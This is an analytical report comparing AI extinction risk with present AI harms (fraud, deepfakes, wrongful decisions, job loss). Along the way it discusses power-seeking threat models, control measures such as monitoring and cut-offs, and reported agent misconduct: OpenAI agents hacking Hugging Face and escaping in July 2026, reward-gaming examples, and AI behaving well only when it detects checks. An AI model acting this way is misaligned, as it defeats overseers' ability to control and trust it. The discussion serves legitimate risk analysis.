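| | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
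|---|---|---|---|
| **Slower forecast: chance of AGI** | 5% | 35% | 65% |
| Risk if extinction given AGI is 1% | 0.05% | 0.35% | 0.65% |
| Risk if extinction given AGI is 20% | 1% | 7% | 13% |
| **Faster forecast: chance of AGI** | 35% | 85% | 95% |
| Risk if extinction given AGI is 1% | 0.35% | 0.85% | 0.95% |
| Risk if extinction given AGI is 20% | 7% | 17% | 19% |

Over five years, the two forecasts of AGI differ by a factor of seven. Over fifty years, they differ by a factor of less than 1.5, because AGI is likely by then even on the slower forecast. The two values for the probability of extinction given AGI differ by a factor of 20 at every horizon. So for anyone looking beyond the next couple of decades, what AGI would do matters more than when it comes.

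The table treats the danger as the same whenever AGI arrives, which is probably wrong. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. If so, the risk from a new system falls to 45% after five years and 30% after 20, and the problem is nearly solved after 50. McAleese calls these numbers very uncertain, but it is plausible that the risk declines over time. A nearer date therefore makes AGI more likely within the horizon and also leaves less time to make it safe.

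Delay also postpones any protection that a safe superintelligence could give us against other dangers. McAleese concludes that delay still reduces the total risk as long as those dangers add less than about 1% a year. Ord puts the total risk at one in six per century and the risk from AI at 10%, which leaves about 7% a century for other dangers, or 0.07% a year, far below McAleese's threshold.

If AGI is near, work on extinction risk is more urgent but may also be less effective. A ten-year research programme would finish too late to help if AGI were five years away, and so would a doctoral student who needs six years of training. Anyone who expects AGI by 2031 should favour measures that work quickly, such as better security at AI companies or rules that slow development, and should spend money now instead of investing it.

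If AGI is fifty years away, there is a good case for leaving most of the work to later people. They will probably be richer, there will be more of them in the field, and they will know what kind of system they have to control. A researcher trying in 1976 to make today's language models safe would have had almost nothing to experiment on. The safety leaders' answers fit this pattern. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards putting in fewer. Some early work keeps its value, such as training people who go on to train others. But nobody knows when AGI will come, and even someone who thinks it is probably decades off might do the most good by preparing for the chance that it comes soon, since nobody else will have time to if it does.

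### Would AGI seek power over everyone?

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* is the most detailed recent attack on the second factor. He grants that power would help an AI achieve almost any goal. But money would help him achieve most of his own goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So besides showing that power is useful, the argument has to establish what he calls "catastrophic goal pursuit", the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue something like power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

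One argument for that claim is that we will train AI systems badly. Researchers have many examples of training that went wrong. A system rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was trained to open chests with keys but learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that a slightly wrong goal, such as caring a little too much about green tea, would threaten no one. He adds that modern language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused for the right reasons.

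A system's refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how it will act when given a task. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although any model of that generation could have explained why hacking is wrong. The hack weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it was nowhere near an attempt to disempower humanity and doesn't establish that AI systems would make one.

There is also a mathematical argument for catastrophic goal pursuit. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. The agent can never leave the shutdown state, but entering a room gives it several states to choose from. They then shuffled the rewards among the states in every possible way. Entering the room was the best move in at least as many of these arrangements as shutting down was. In that sense, staying switched on is the better choice for most goals, and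 Turner and colleagues conjectured that the same is true of gathering resources at everyone else's expense.

In reply, Thorstad imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among forever but never leave. In each state the agent counts a different number of sheep. Dreamland offers more options than any room, so by Turner's reasoning most agents would go there and stay, and we would have an easy way to make AI safe. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what clever agents do. We also learn little about a particular agent from the fact that most shuffled versions of its goals would favour survival, because it acts on the goals it has.

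This is a convincing criticism of the theorem, but defenders don't need it, because they don't think AI systems get their goals at random. They worry that training rewards whatever scores well, and that a system that pursues its aims persistently and hides its mistakes may score very well.

They can also say that Thorstad demands too much. Carlsmith's fourth step requires only that some misaligned systems seek power, not that a wide range of them do. If each of 100 powerful systems independently had a 1% chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one would is 63%. Sceptics can answer that if only one did, the other 99 might help us stop it, so a single rogue system is much less dangerous than a hundred. That seems right if the rogue system isn't far more capable than the others.

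Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the claim of catastrophic goal pursuit, but he doesn't show that the claim is false. If those arguments were the only reason to expect a catastrophe, their failure should greatly lower the probability of extinction if AGI comes, but not to zero.

### Would people have time to step in?

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* argues more from how slowly the world adopts new technology than from what AI would want. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Rules and liability slow adoption further in hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an AI that took its orders too literally could ever get control of anything important. It would fail at small jobs first, so people wouldn't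 give it bigger ones. People could also limit what AI systems can do, without having to trust them, through measures such as monitoring, audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs.

The slow spread of AI through hospitals does little to protect us from a model inside the company that built it, because AI companies adopt their own products immediately. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. If AI takes over AI research first, a system could become very capable while most employers are still using the previous version. But OpenAI still describes humans as central to its research. Agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing the code to run models for users.

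The claim that untrustworthy systems would fail at small jobs is also limited. It holds for a clumsy AI, but not for one that behaves well because it can tell that people are checking. Thorstad himself lists the difficulty of detecting hidden goals among the reasons for concern.

The more general version of this argument is that extinction requires many things to go wrong in a row. Developers have to miss the problem in testing, operators have to miss it in use, attempts to switch the system off have to fail, governments have to fail to act, and the system has to find a way to kill people on every continent. If there is an 80% chance that the disaster is stopped at each of these five steps, the chance that it gets through all five is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%.

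Many forecasters expect warnings. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Some panellists thought such events would lead to strict safeguards before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, though the company had already released them.

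The calculation wrongly treats the checkpoints as independent. A system that can deceive its testers can probably deceive its operators, and a company in a race has the same reason to ignore every warning. If there is a 1% chance that a common cause defeats all five checkpoints, the risk is 1% + 0.99 × 0.03%, or about 1.03%, more than thirty times the earlier figure. The number of checkpoints then hardly matters, because nearly all the risk comes from the common cause.

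Some checkpoints have already failed, as when OpenAI missed its agents' escape in July. But people responded, and the company's safety research grew significantly faster after the incident. Both optimists and pessimists on the forecasting panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to respond, so the checkpoints would also be weaker if AGI came soon. The argument is weakest for misuse, because a group that releases a plague designed with AI has to get past far fewer checkpoints than a machine that has to take over the world.

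### Are these numbers probabilities?

Forecasts of AI's abilities have a mixed track record. In 2022, AI researchers expected AI to start writing simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that by the end of the year the best model would manage 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Experts also differ widely over achievements that would be easy to recognise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they put the chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 at 60%, but a quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

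Specialists in forecasting AI have repeatedly changed their minds, in both directions. The AI Futures Project is known for a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one of the group's leaders, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028. By November, the group's latest update was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The group's members are also less certain than its headline dates suggest. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

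Ajeya Cotra, another well-known forecaster, predicted early in 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, and she published a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is loose, but her original prediction seems to have been fairly accurate.

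No such record exists or could exist for extinction given AGI, because nobody has seen a superintelligence and nobody would survive an extinction to check the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor an accepted theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard their estimates as feelings expressed as numbers.

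People who decline to give a number are right about the evidence, but policy still depends on a judgment of the risk. A government that spends nothing on preventing extinction by AI is acting as if the risk is very low, and one that halts development is acting as if it is high. The estimates are probabilities in the sense of degrees of confidence, but they aren't calculated from past cases as an insurer's are, so the difference between 4% and 5% isn't meaningful.

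Forecasters disagree so widely that it is hard to settle on even a rough figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to bring together 22 people who disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Specialists know more about AI, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have proved their skill on questions that resolve within a year or two, and that skill may not carry over to a forecast for 2100.

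Averaging the two groups' estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to the higher number and comes to about 1.7%.

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom distrusts very low estimates in particular because the analysis behind them may be mistaken, and the chance of a mistake can be much larger than the estimated risk. Suppose a careful study puts the risk of extinction given AGI at 0.01%. If there is a 10% chance that its reasoning is flawed, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.5%, which is fifty times the study's estimate.

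The same correction can raise a low estimate by a large factor, but it barely lowers a high one. If a study finds a 50% risk, with a 10% chance that it is flawed and the true risk is only 1%, the overall risk is still about 45%. The possibility of flawed reasoning is therefore a good reason not to accept the checkpoint calculation's 0.03% at face value. But the 5% in the earlier example was a guess. If the risk in the flawed case were 0.1%, the overall risk would be about 0.02%, only twice what the study found. Bostrom's point shows that nobody can be confident of a figure close to zero, but it isn't evidence for a high one.

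## How large are the harms AI does today?

Comparing extinction risk with present harms requires a figure for present harms, and nobody publishes one. The available data are mostly counts of incidents. The AI Incident Database, whose editors collect reports of AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. An OECD monitor, which gathers news automatically in many languages, has recently averaged 326 a month, about eleven times the database's 2025 rate.

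Neither count is a good measure of the amount of harm, because one incident can involve a single fake video or thousands of ruined families. The database's editors also rely heavily on English-language media. Experts disagree about how bad a given incident was, too. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers rated the severity of the same ten incidents, and their agreement scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is more useful to take the main harms one at a time and ask how much AI added to each.

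### Wrongful decisions

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is among the best-documented cases. Between 2004 and 2019 the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, stopped their benefits and told them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of a tiny mistake. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). Marriages broke up and people lost their houses.

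By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the state had recognised 43,753 as wronged, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The average award was about €40,400, or roughly €1.77 billion in all. But awards are a poor measure of loss, since official answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) show that about 60% of these parents received the minimum of €30,000, however little they had lost. Others lost far more, and over 20,000 have applied for further damages.

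The number of victims is disputed. The newspaper NRC reported in June that at least 20,000 of the parents compensated in the benefits scandal were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Many had qualified on the grounds that the tax office stopped their benefits without writing to them first, but records suggest that it did write. The responsible minister called this account incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She said the records show only that a standard letter went out, and she refused to reassess everyone.

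If NRC is right, the compensation owed to real victims was about €1 billion. An older estimate in NL Times put the whole recovery operation at €11.7 billion, and DutchNews.nl more recently reported in a headline that compensation may cost €14 billion. The highest plausible figure for this affair is therefore about 14 times the lowest.

It is even harder to say how much of this harm an algorithm caused. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) blames an algorithm that the tax office used to detect fraud. But Amnesty International dates that risk-scoring system to 2013, nine years after the first wrongful demands. The minister's letter lists five signs that the office treated a parent with bias, such as stopping payments without an individual assessment or cutting them over the slightest irregularity. None of these signs depends on whether a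 computer selected the parent. The algorithm helped decide whom officials investigated, but harsh rules and the officials themselves made the investigations ruinous.

### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints about online crime in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million out of $20.9 billion for all online crime. People over 60 made 3,143 of these complaints but lost $352 million, or about $112,000 per complaint.

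"AI-related" means only that the complaint mentions AI. A complaint about a scammer who sold shares in an imaginary AI trading system would count, even if the scammer used no AI. But many victims never report a fraud, and someone who wired money after hearing a cloned voice may not know that the voice was fake. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks the figures may be too low.

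Fraud was also common long before AI. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if criminals couldn't have stolen any of the money reported in the AI-related complaints without AI, that money would account for only about a fifth of the rise.

AI's contribution is easier to identify with sexual deepfakes, because few people used to have the skill to fake a convincing nude photograph of a classmate. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that the chatbot Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Financial losses are a bad measure of this harm, because a girl whose classmates pass around a fake picture of her loses no money. The FBI received 355 AI-related complaints from people under 18 in 2025, with total losses of $126,391. It also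 received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images, but it doesn't say how many of the images were fake.

### Chatbots and mental health

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Other families have brought similar cases, but the number of lawsuits is a weak guide to how many deaths chatbots have contributed to. Most bereaved families don't sue, many never see the conversations, and a complaint gives only one side's account.

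In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that in a given week about 0.15% of its users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, about 1.2 million people in the first group and 560,000 in the second might be at risk.

These numbers don't measure ChatGPT's effect on suicide. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, so we should expect roughly 72,000 deaths a year among 800 million users even if ChatGPT has no effect on them. If chatbots raised that number by 5%, they would cause 3,600 extra deaths a year. If they prevented more suicides than they caused, there would be fewer deaths overall. Nobody has shown which is true. Even if the net effect were close to zero, chatbots could still have caused many deaths, and saving other people wouldn't undo them.

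### Job loss

US employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up 160% from the same period of 2025. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported these figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In November alone, employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts, compared with 6,280 in November 2025, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025).

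Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) shows that employers announced 41% fewer job cuts overall than in the same months of 2025. More than half of that fall came from government, where cuts had been unusually high. Employers blamed AI for a growing share of the remaining cuts. They may really be replacing people with AI, or they may be giving investors a more flattering reason for cuts they would have made anyway. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that labour-market data don't support the employers' explanation, and 中财网 cites several studies that find no mass unemployment from AI so far.

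Layoff announcements don't count people whom companies never hire, such as graduates who can't find a first job, and AI seems to affect workers early in their careers most. Announcements can also cover several years, as with Procter & Gamble's plan to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Society loses less than the worker does, because someone else gains part of the lost wages through lower costs. But the worker doesn't get that gain, so it makes sense to count the whole loss when asking who is harmed.

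### War and medicine

Yuval Abraham reported that Lavender, the Israeli army's targeting tool, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample found about 10% were errors, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The army denied using AI to identify militants. Even if the report is accurate, these figures don't give a death toll, because the army didn't kill everyone on the list and killed many people who weren't on it. Officers decided how many bystanders they would accept killing for each target. AI may have made targeting faster, since human analysts would take far longer to compile a list that long.

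Medicine has better records but no count of deaths caused by AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices that US regulators had authorised. A recall means a device had a fault, but the fault may not have hurt anyone. Some errors don't look like faults. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that picked patients for extra care by predicting the cost of their care. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software ranked Black patients as less in need. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those picked from 17.7% to 46.5%.

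The harm done by medical AI should be compared with the harm doctors do without it. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker et al., 2023) estimates that 371,000 Americans die each year after a misdiagnosis. An AI adds nothing to that number when it misses a tumour the radiologist would also have missed, and it lowers the number if it misses fewer tumours than she would, though it may miss some that she would have caught.

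### A rough yearly range

The range below is this report's own estimate for the whole world, and most of the percentages behind it are guesses. Each death counts as $10 million, the value of a statistical life in the US, which is what agencies there use to value preventing one death through small reductions in risk across many people. If an average victim loses 40 healthy years, each year is worth $250,000. The US figure applies everywhere, so a death in Gaza counts as much as one in Ohio. A euro counts as $1.15.

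| Harm | Low assumption | Low, $bn | High assumption | High, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful decisions | One affair like the Dutch one at a time, €1.77bn over 15 years, half due to AI | 0.07 | Ten at a time, €14bn each over 15 years, all due to AI | 11 |
| Fraud | Half of the FBI's AI-related losses | 0.4 | Victims report a tenth of losses, and the world loses four times as much as the US | 36 |
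| Job loss | AI caused a tenth of the 155,000 US cuts a year blamed on it; each worker loses $80,000 | 1.2 | AI caused all of them and three times as many elsewhere; each worker loses $160,000 | 99 |
| Suicides | 20 deaths | 0.2 | 3,600 deaths | 36 |
| Psychosis and mania | AI causes 0.1% of 560,000 cases, each costing half a healthy year | 0.07 | AI causes 10% of them | 7 |
| War | 0.1% of about 160,000 deaths a year in organised violence | 1.6 | 5% of them | 80 |
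| Medicine | AI adds 0.01% to US deaths after misdiagnosis | 0.4 | AI adds 1%, and as many deaths again elsewhere | 74 |
| **Total** | | **about 4** | | **about 340** |

The estimated number of deaths alone is about 220 to 19,000 a year. Adding the other losses at the same prices brings the total to the equivalent of 400 to 34,000 deaths, or 16,000 to 1.4 million healthy life-years. For comparison, road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. The high total is 85 times the low one, mainly because nobody knows how many deaths and lost jobs AI is responsible for. Finding out would take studies that compare people exposed to a system with similar people who weren't, and more incident reports wouldn't help much. A break-even calculation also has to use this range of totals.

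If harm grows as AI spreads, a figure for one year understates the harm in the decades ahead. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Some of that increase may come from journalists paying more attention, so harm has probably grown more slowly. But even at 20% a year, the next ten years would bring 26 times this year's harm, compared with 10 times if harm stayed constant, and the next twenty would bring 187 times instead of 20. This growth may not last. Cars became much safer per mile as driving spread, and AI could become safer too if companies and regulators fix what goes wrong. Comparing present harms with extinction over twenty years means multiplying the annual range by at least 20, and perhaps by much more.

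### What the total leaves out

The table has no row for sexual deepfakes, because any monetary value put on the humiliation would be arbitrary. It also leaves out surveillance, disinformation and political manipulation. Noema gives the example of facial recognition that lets a government track people and limit their freedom. A citizen who stays away from a protest because a camera might recognise her has lost some of that freedom, but she files no complaint and no database records the loss. If such harms weaken democracies, they could affect many more people than those being watched, and may also influence later catastrophes.

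Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that omissions like these are systematic. It is easier to put a large number on extinction than to put any number on dignity or justice, so a method that only compares numbers favours extinction risk before anyone looks at the evidence. They are right about the direction of the bias, although extinction would also involve losses that a death toll doesn't capture. Multiplying the high estimate by ten to cover the omissions would bring it to $3.4 trillion a year, which is enormous but still finite.

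### Can a larger total outweigh an injustice?

Loi and his co-authors, who write for AlgorithmWatch, also raise an objection that doesn't depend on the figures. They argue that moral worth, as Kant understood it, can't be added up, and that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. Timnit Gebru and other critics stress who the victims are. The Dutch parents depended on benefits and had little power to fight the tax office. The people responsible can also be identified, which is why Gebru wants AI companies held liable under existing law. A parent who lost her child because of a false accusation is owed an apology, compensation and a change in the system, even if some other danger threatens a billion people.

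The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an example that supports this view. A technician is trapped in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Most people think we should free him at once, however many viewers there are. If they are right, we should sometimes compare the people affected one by one and help the person with the strongest claim, rather than add up small losses until they outweigh a large one.

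But extinction would kill all 8 billion people alive, and each of them has a claim at least as strong as the technician's, unlike viewers who would only miss a football match. Scanlon's example works better against the astronomical totals, because people who will never exist may have no claims. It also has some force when the chance of helping is tiny. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess, $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Suppose the same money could certainly stop a government from wrongly taking 1,000 children from their parents. Each of those families has far more at stake than any one person who gains an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of survival. Across everyone alive, though, the extinction work saves 80,000 lives in expectation.

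Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reply that we routinely add up small risks across many people. A crash barrier on a motorway makes each driver only slightly safer, but we build it because we know it will save somebody. If we refused to add up small chances, we would let many people die whom we couldn't identify in advance. The victims of an AI catastrophe would also include the world's poorest and least powerful people, who have no say in what AI companies build. A consequentialist can also treat injustice as an extra harm, for example by counting a wrongful loss as ten times worse than an accidental one. Loi and colleagues would presumably reject this approach, because it still allows a right to be outweighed if the benefits are large enough.

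A better reply is that a right mainly restricts what its holder's government or employer may do to her. The tax office may not ruin an innocent family, even if the money it recovers would pay for a hospital. That doesn't mean a charity with no part in the affair must help that family first. The Dutch state has the duty to compensate the family, and since we can identify who is responsible, we have a reason to make them pay instead of a donor.

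This reply works for private donors and for researchers choosing a career, but not for a government that ran a faulty system or a company that sold one. Both owe their victims a remedy, however much they spend on preventing extinction. Many victims can't get one without lawyers, journalists and campaigners, whose work often depends on donors. A donor might reasonably give that work extra weight, but would have to decide how much.

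## How high must the probability be for extinction risk to come first?

A donor who gives injustice extra weight can add that weight to the total for present harms, but still has to compare the total with a loss that may never happen. It helps to ask how likely extinction would have to be for the two causes to do equal good. They do equal good when

probability of extinction × loss × fraction of the risk removed = present harms × fraction of the harms removed

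Dividing both sides by the loss and by the fraction of the risk removed gives

**Break-even probability** = (present harms ÷ loss from extinction) × (tractability of present harms ÷ tractability of extinction risk)

If the probability of extinction is above this threshold, the next million dollars does more expected good spent on extinction risk; otherwise, it does more spent on present harms. The harms and the probability have to cover the same period.

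### An illustration

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI systems already in use will cause 2 million deaths over the next 20 years, and that extinction would kill the 8.2 billion people now alive. If the same money would reduce either problem by the same fraction, the break-even probability of extinction is 2 million divided by 8.2 billion, which is 0.024%, or about 1 in 4,100. If the money would remove 100 times as large a fraction of present harms as of extinction risk, the break-even probability rises to 2.4%, or about 1 in 41.

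Including future people, at Bostrom's smallest figure of 10^16 lives, lowers the break-even probability to 2 in 10 billion if the two causes are equally tractable, and to 1 in 50 million if present harms are 100 times as tractable. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figure can decide which cause comes first while knowing almost nothing about present harms.

The required probability of AGI is the break-even probability divided by the probability of extinction given AGI. If the probability of extinction given AGI is 20%, a break-even probability of 2.4% requires a 12% chance of AGI within 20 years. If it is 5%, the required chance is 49%. If it is 1%, even certain AGI would not be enough, because the risk of extinction would be only 1%.

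The figure of two million deaths was invented. AI now does harm roughly equivalent to 400 to 34,000 deaths a year, or 8,000 to 680,000 over 20 years if nothing changes. If the high annual figure grew by 20% a year, the 20-year total would be about 6.4 million, and multiplying that by ten to account for surveillance and other harms that are hard to quantify gives 64 million. The table counts only the 8.2 billion people now alive, and its last two columns assume that present harms are 100 times as tractable as extinction risk.

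| Present harms over 20 years | Break-even, equal tractability | Break-even, present harms 100 times as tractable | Chance of AGI needed if extinction given AGI is 20% | Chance needed if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 deaths | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% |
| 680,000 | 0.008% | 0.8% | 4% | 83% |
| 6.4 million | 0.08% | 7.8% | 39% | No chance is enough |
| 64 million | 0.8% | 78% | No chance is enough | No chance is enough |

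If the two problems are equally tractable, the break-even probability stays below 1% even with the most generous count of present harms. Most forecasts of extinction from AI are above 1%, though the superforecasters' is 0.4% by 2100. For someone who accepts the higher forecasts, the case for putting present harms first therefore depends mainly on tractability.

### Are present harms a hundred times as tractable?

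Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 1% of the risk from AI. If that is right, and present harms are 100 times as tractable, then $1 billion would remove all present harms. In the illustration, that would mean preventing 2 million deaths for $500 each, an eighth of what it costs to save a life with bednets. That seems implausible for problems as different as voice-cloning fraud and errors in military targeting.

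A more modest assumption is that work on present harms saves lives as cheaply as bednets do, at $4,000 each. A billion dollars then prevents 250,000 deaths, or 12.5% of the 2 million, which makes present harms 12.5 times as tractable as extinction risk. The break-even probability is then 0.3%. This result doesn't depend on the total amount of present harm, because if the total were twice as large, $1 billion would remove half the percentage and save the same number of lives.

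The result is much more sensitive to the guess about how much risk extinction work removes. If $1 billion removes only 0.1% of the risk, the break-even probability is 3%. If it removes 0.001%, the pessimistic figure that Greaves and MacAskill consider unreasonable, even certain extinction wouldn't justify the spending for someone who counts only people now alive. It would save 82,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the 250,000.

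Present harms may be easier to reduce. A government can order its tax office to stop using a faulty scoring system and check a year later whether fewer families have lost their benefits, whereas nobody can check whether a piece of safety research has prevented an extinction. But work on extinction risk has had little money, so its best opportunities may still be unfunded. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* noted that in 2020 only one major foundation made AI safety and policy a key focus, and that it spent less than $30 million a year on them. Greaves and MacAskill call this neglect crucial to their argument, and they aren't sure their conclusion would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

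They also point out that a donor who finds nothing useful to fund can pay for research into what would work, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. To show that extinction risk is intractable, a critic would have to be nearly certain that no useful measure exists and that nobody will find one. This reply works only if AGI is far enough away to leave time for the research.

### Thresholds in practice

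In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had to decide whether AI was likely enough to matter soon. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used the term "transformative AI" for systems that would bring about a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was moderately confident that the chance of such systems within 20 years was at least 10%, and highly confident that it was at least 1%. Coefficient Giving's companion essay from the same year, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, treats a "nontrivial probability" like this, together with the size of the consequences, as a reason to make AI a priority.

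The 10% was an estimate that the funder found high enough, though people sometimes describe it as a criterion. It doesn't imply that the funder would have rejected the cause at 5%. It is also the probability that transformative AI will be developed, not that it will cause a disaster. If transformative AI had a 20% chance of causing extinction, a 10% chance of developing it would mean a 2% risk of extinction. That is 80 times the break-even probability in the illustration if extinction risk and present harms are equally tractable, but slightly below break-even if present harms are 100 times as tractable.

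Karnofsky's 20-year forecast runs until 2036. He left Open Philanthropy in 2024, but it continued to list the essay among its main writings on AI and to cite AI's potential as one reason it began funding this work. More recent forecasts make his 10% look cautious. The expert panel's figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and AI safety leaders think AGI is more likely than not by 2033, though both groups were asked about AGI, not about a change comparable to the industrial revolution.

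Governments have acted on much smaller chances. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which began in 1996, had cost $71 million by 2012 and tracked more than 90% of the asteroids over a kilometre wide that pass near the Earth. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 3 billion. In expectation, that would save about three of the people now alive, at about $24 million each. But smaller asteroids could kill millions without ending humanity, so the survey isn't evidence that the US government would pay that much to prevent extinction alone.

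### Pascal's mugging

For someone who counts 10^16 lives, a 1 in 50 million chance of extinction is enough to put extinction risk first, even if present harms are 100 times as tractable. Many people see this as a sign that something is wrong with expected value. The best-known illustration is Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), about a problem that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had named two years earlier.

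In a thought experiment, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. He says he has magical powers and will repay Pascal tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) chance that the mugger is telling the truth, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one happy day. Pascal hands it over because he maximises expected value and puts no limit on how good an outcome can be. If he had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more days.

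Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal gives a better answer. The mugger offers to repay him 2,000 times what is in the wallet, and Pascal says this is much less likely than repaying him ten times as much, because he doubts the man has that much money. If the probability falls at least as fast as the prize grows, bigger promises don't help the mugger. This seems a sensible way to treat a stranger who can name any number he likes. It is less convincing against the estimates of future lives, because those draw on astronomers' calculations of how long the Earth will stay habitable, which weren't made to persuade anyone to hand over money.

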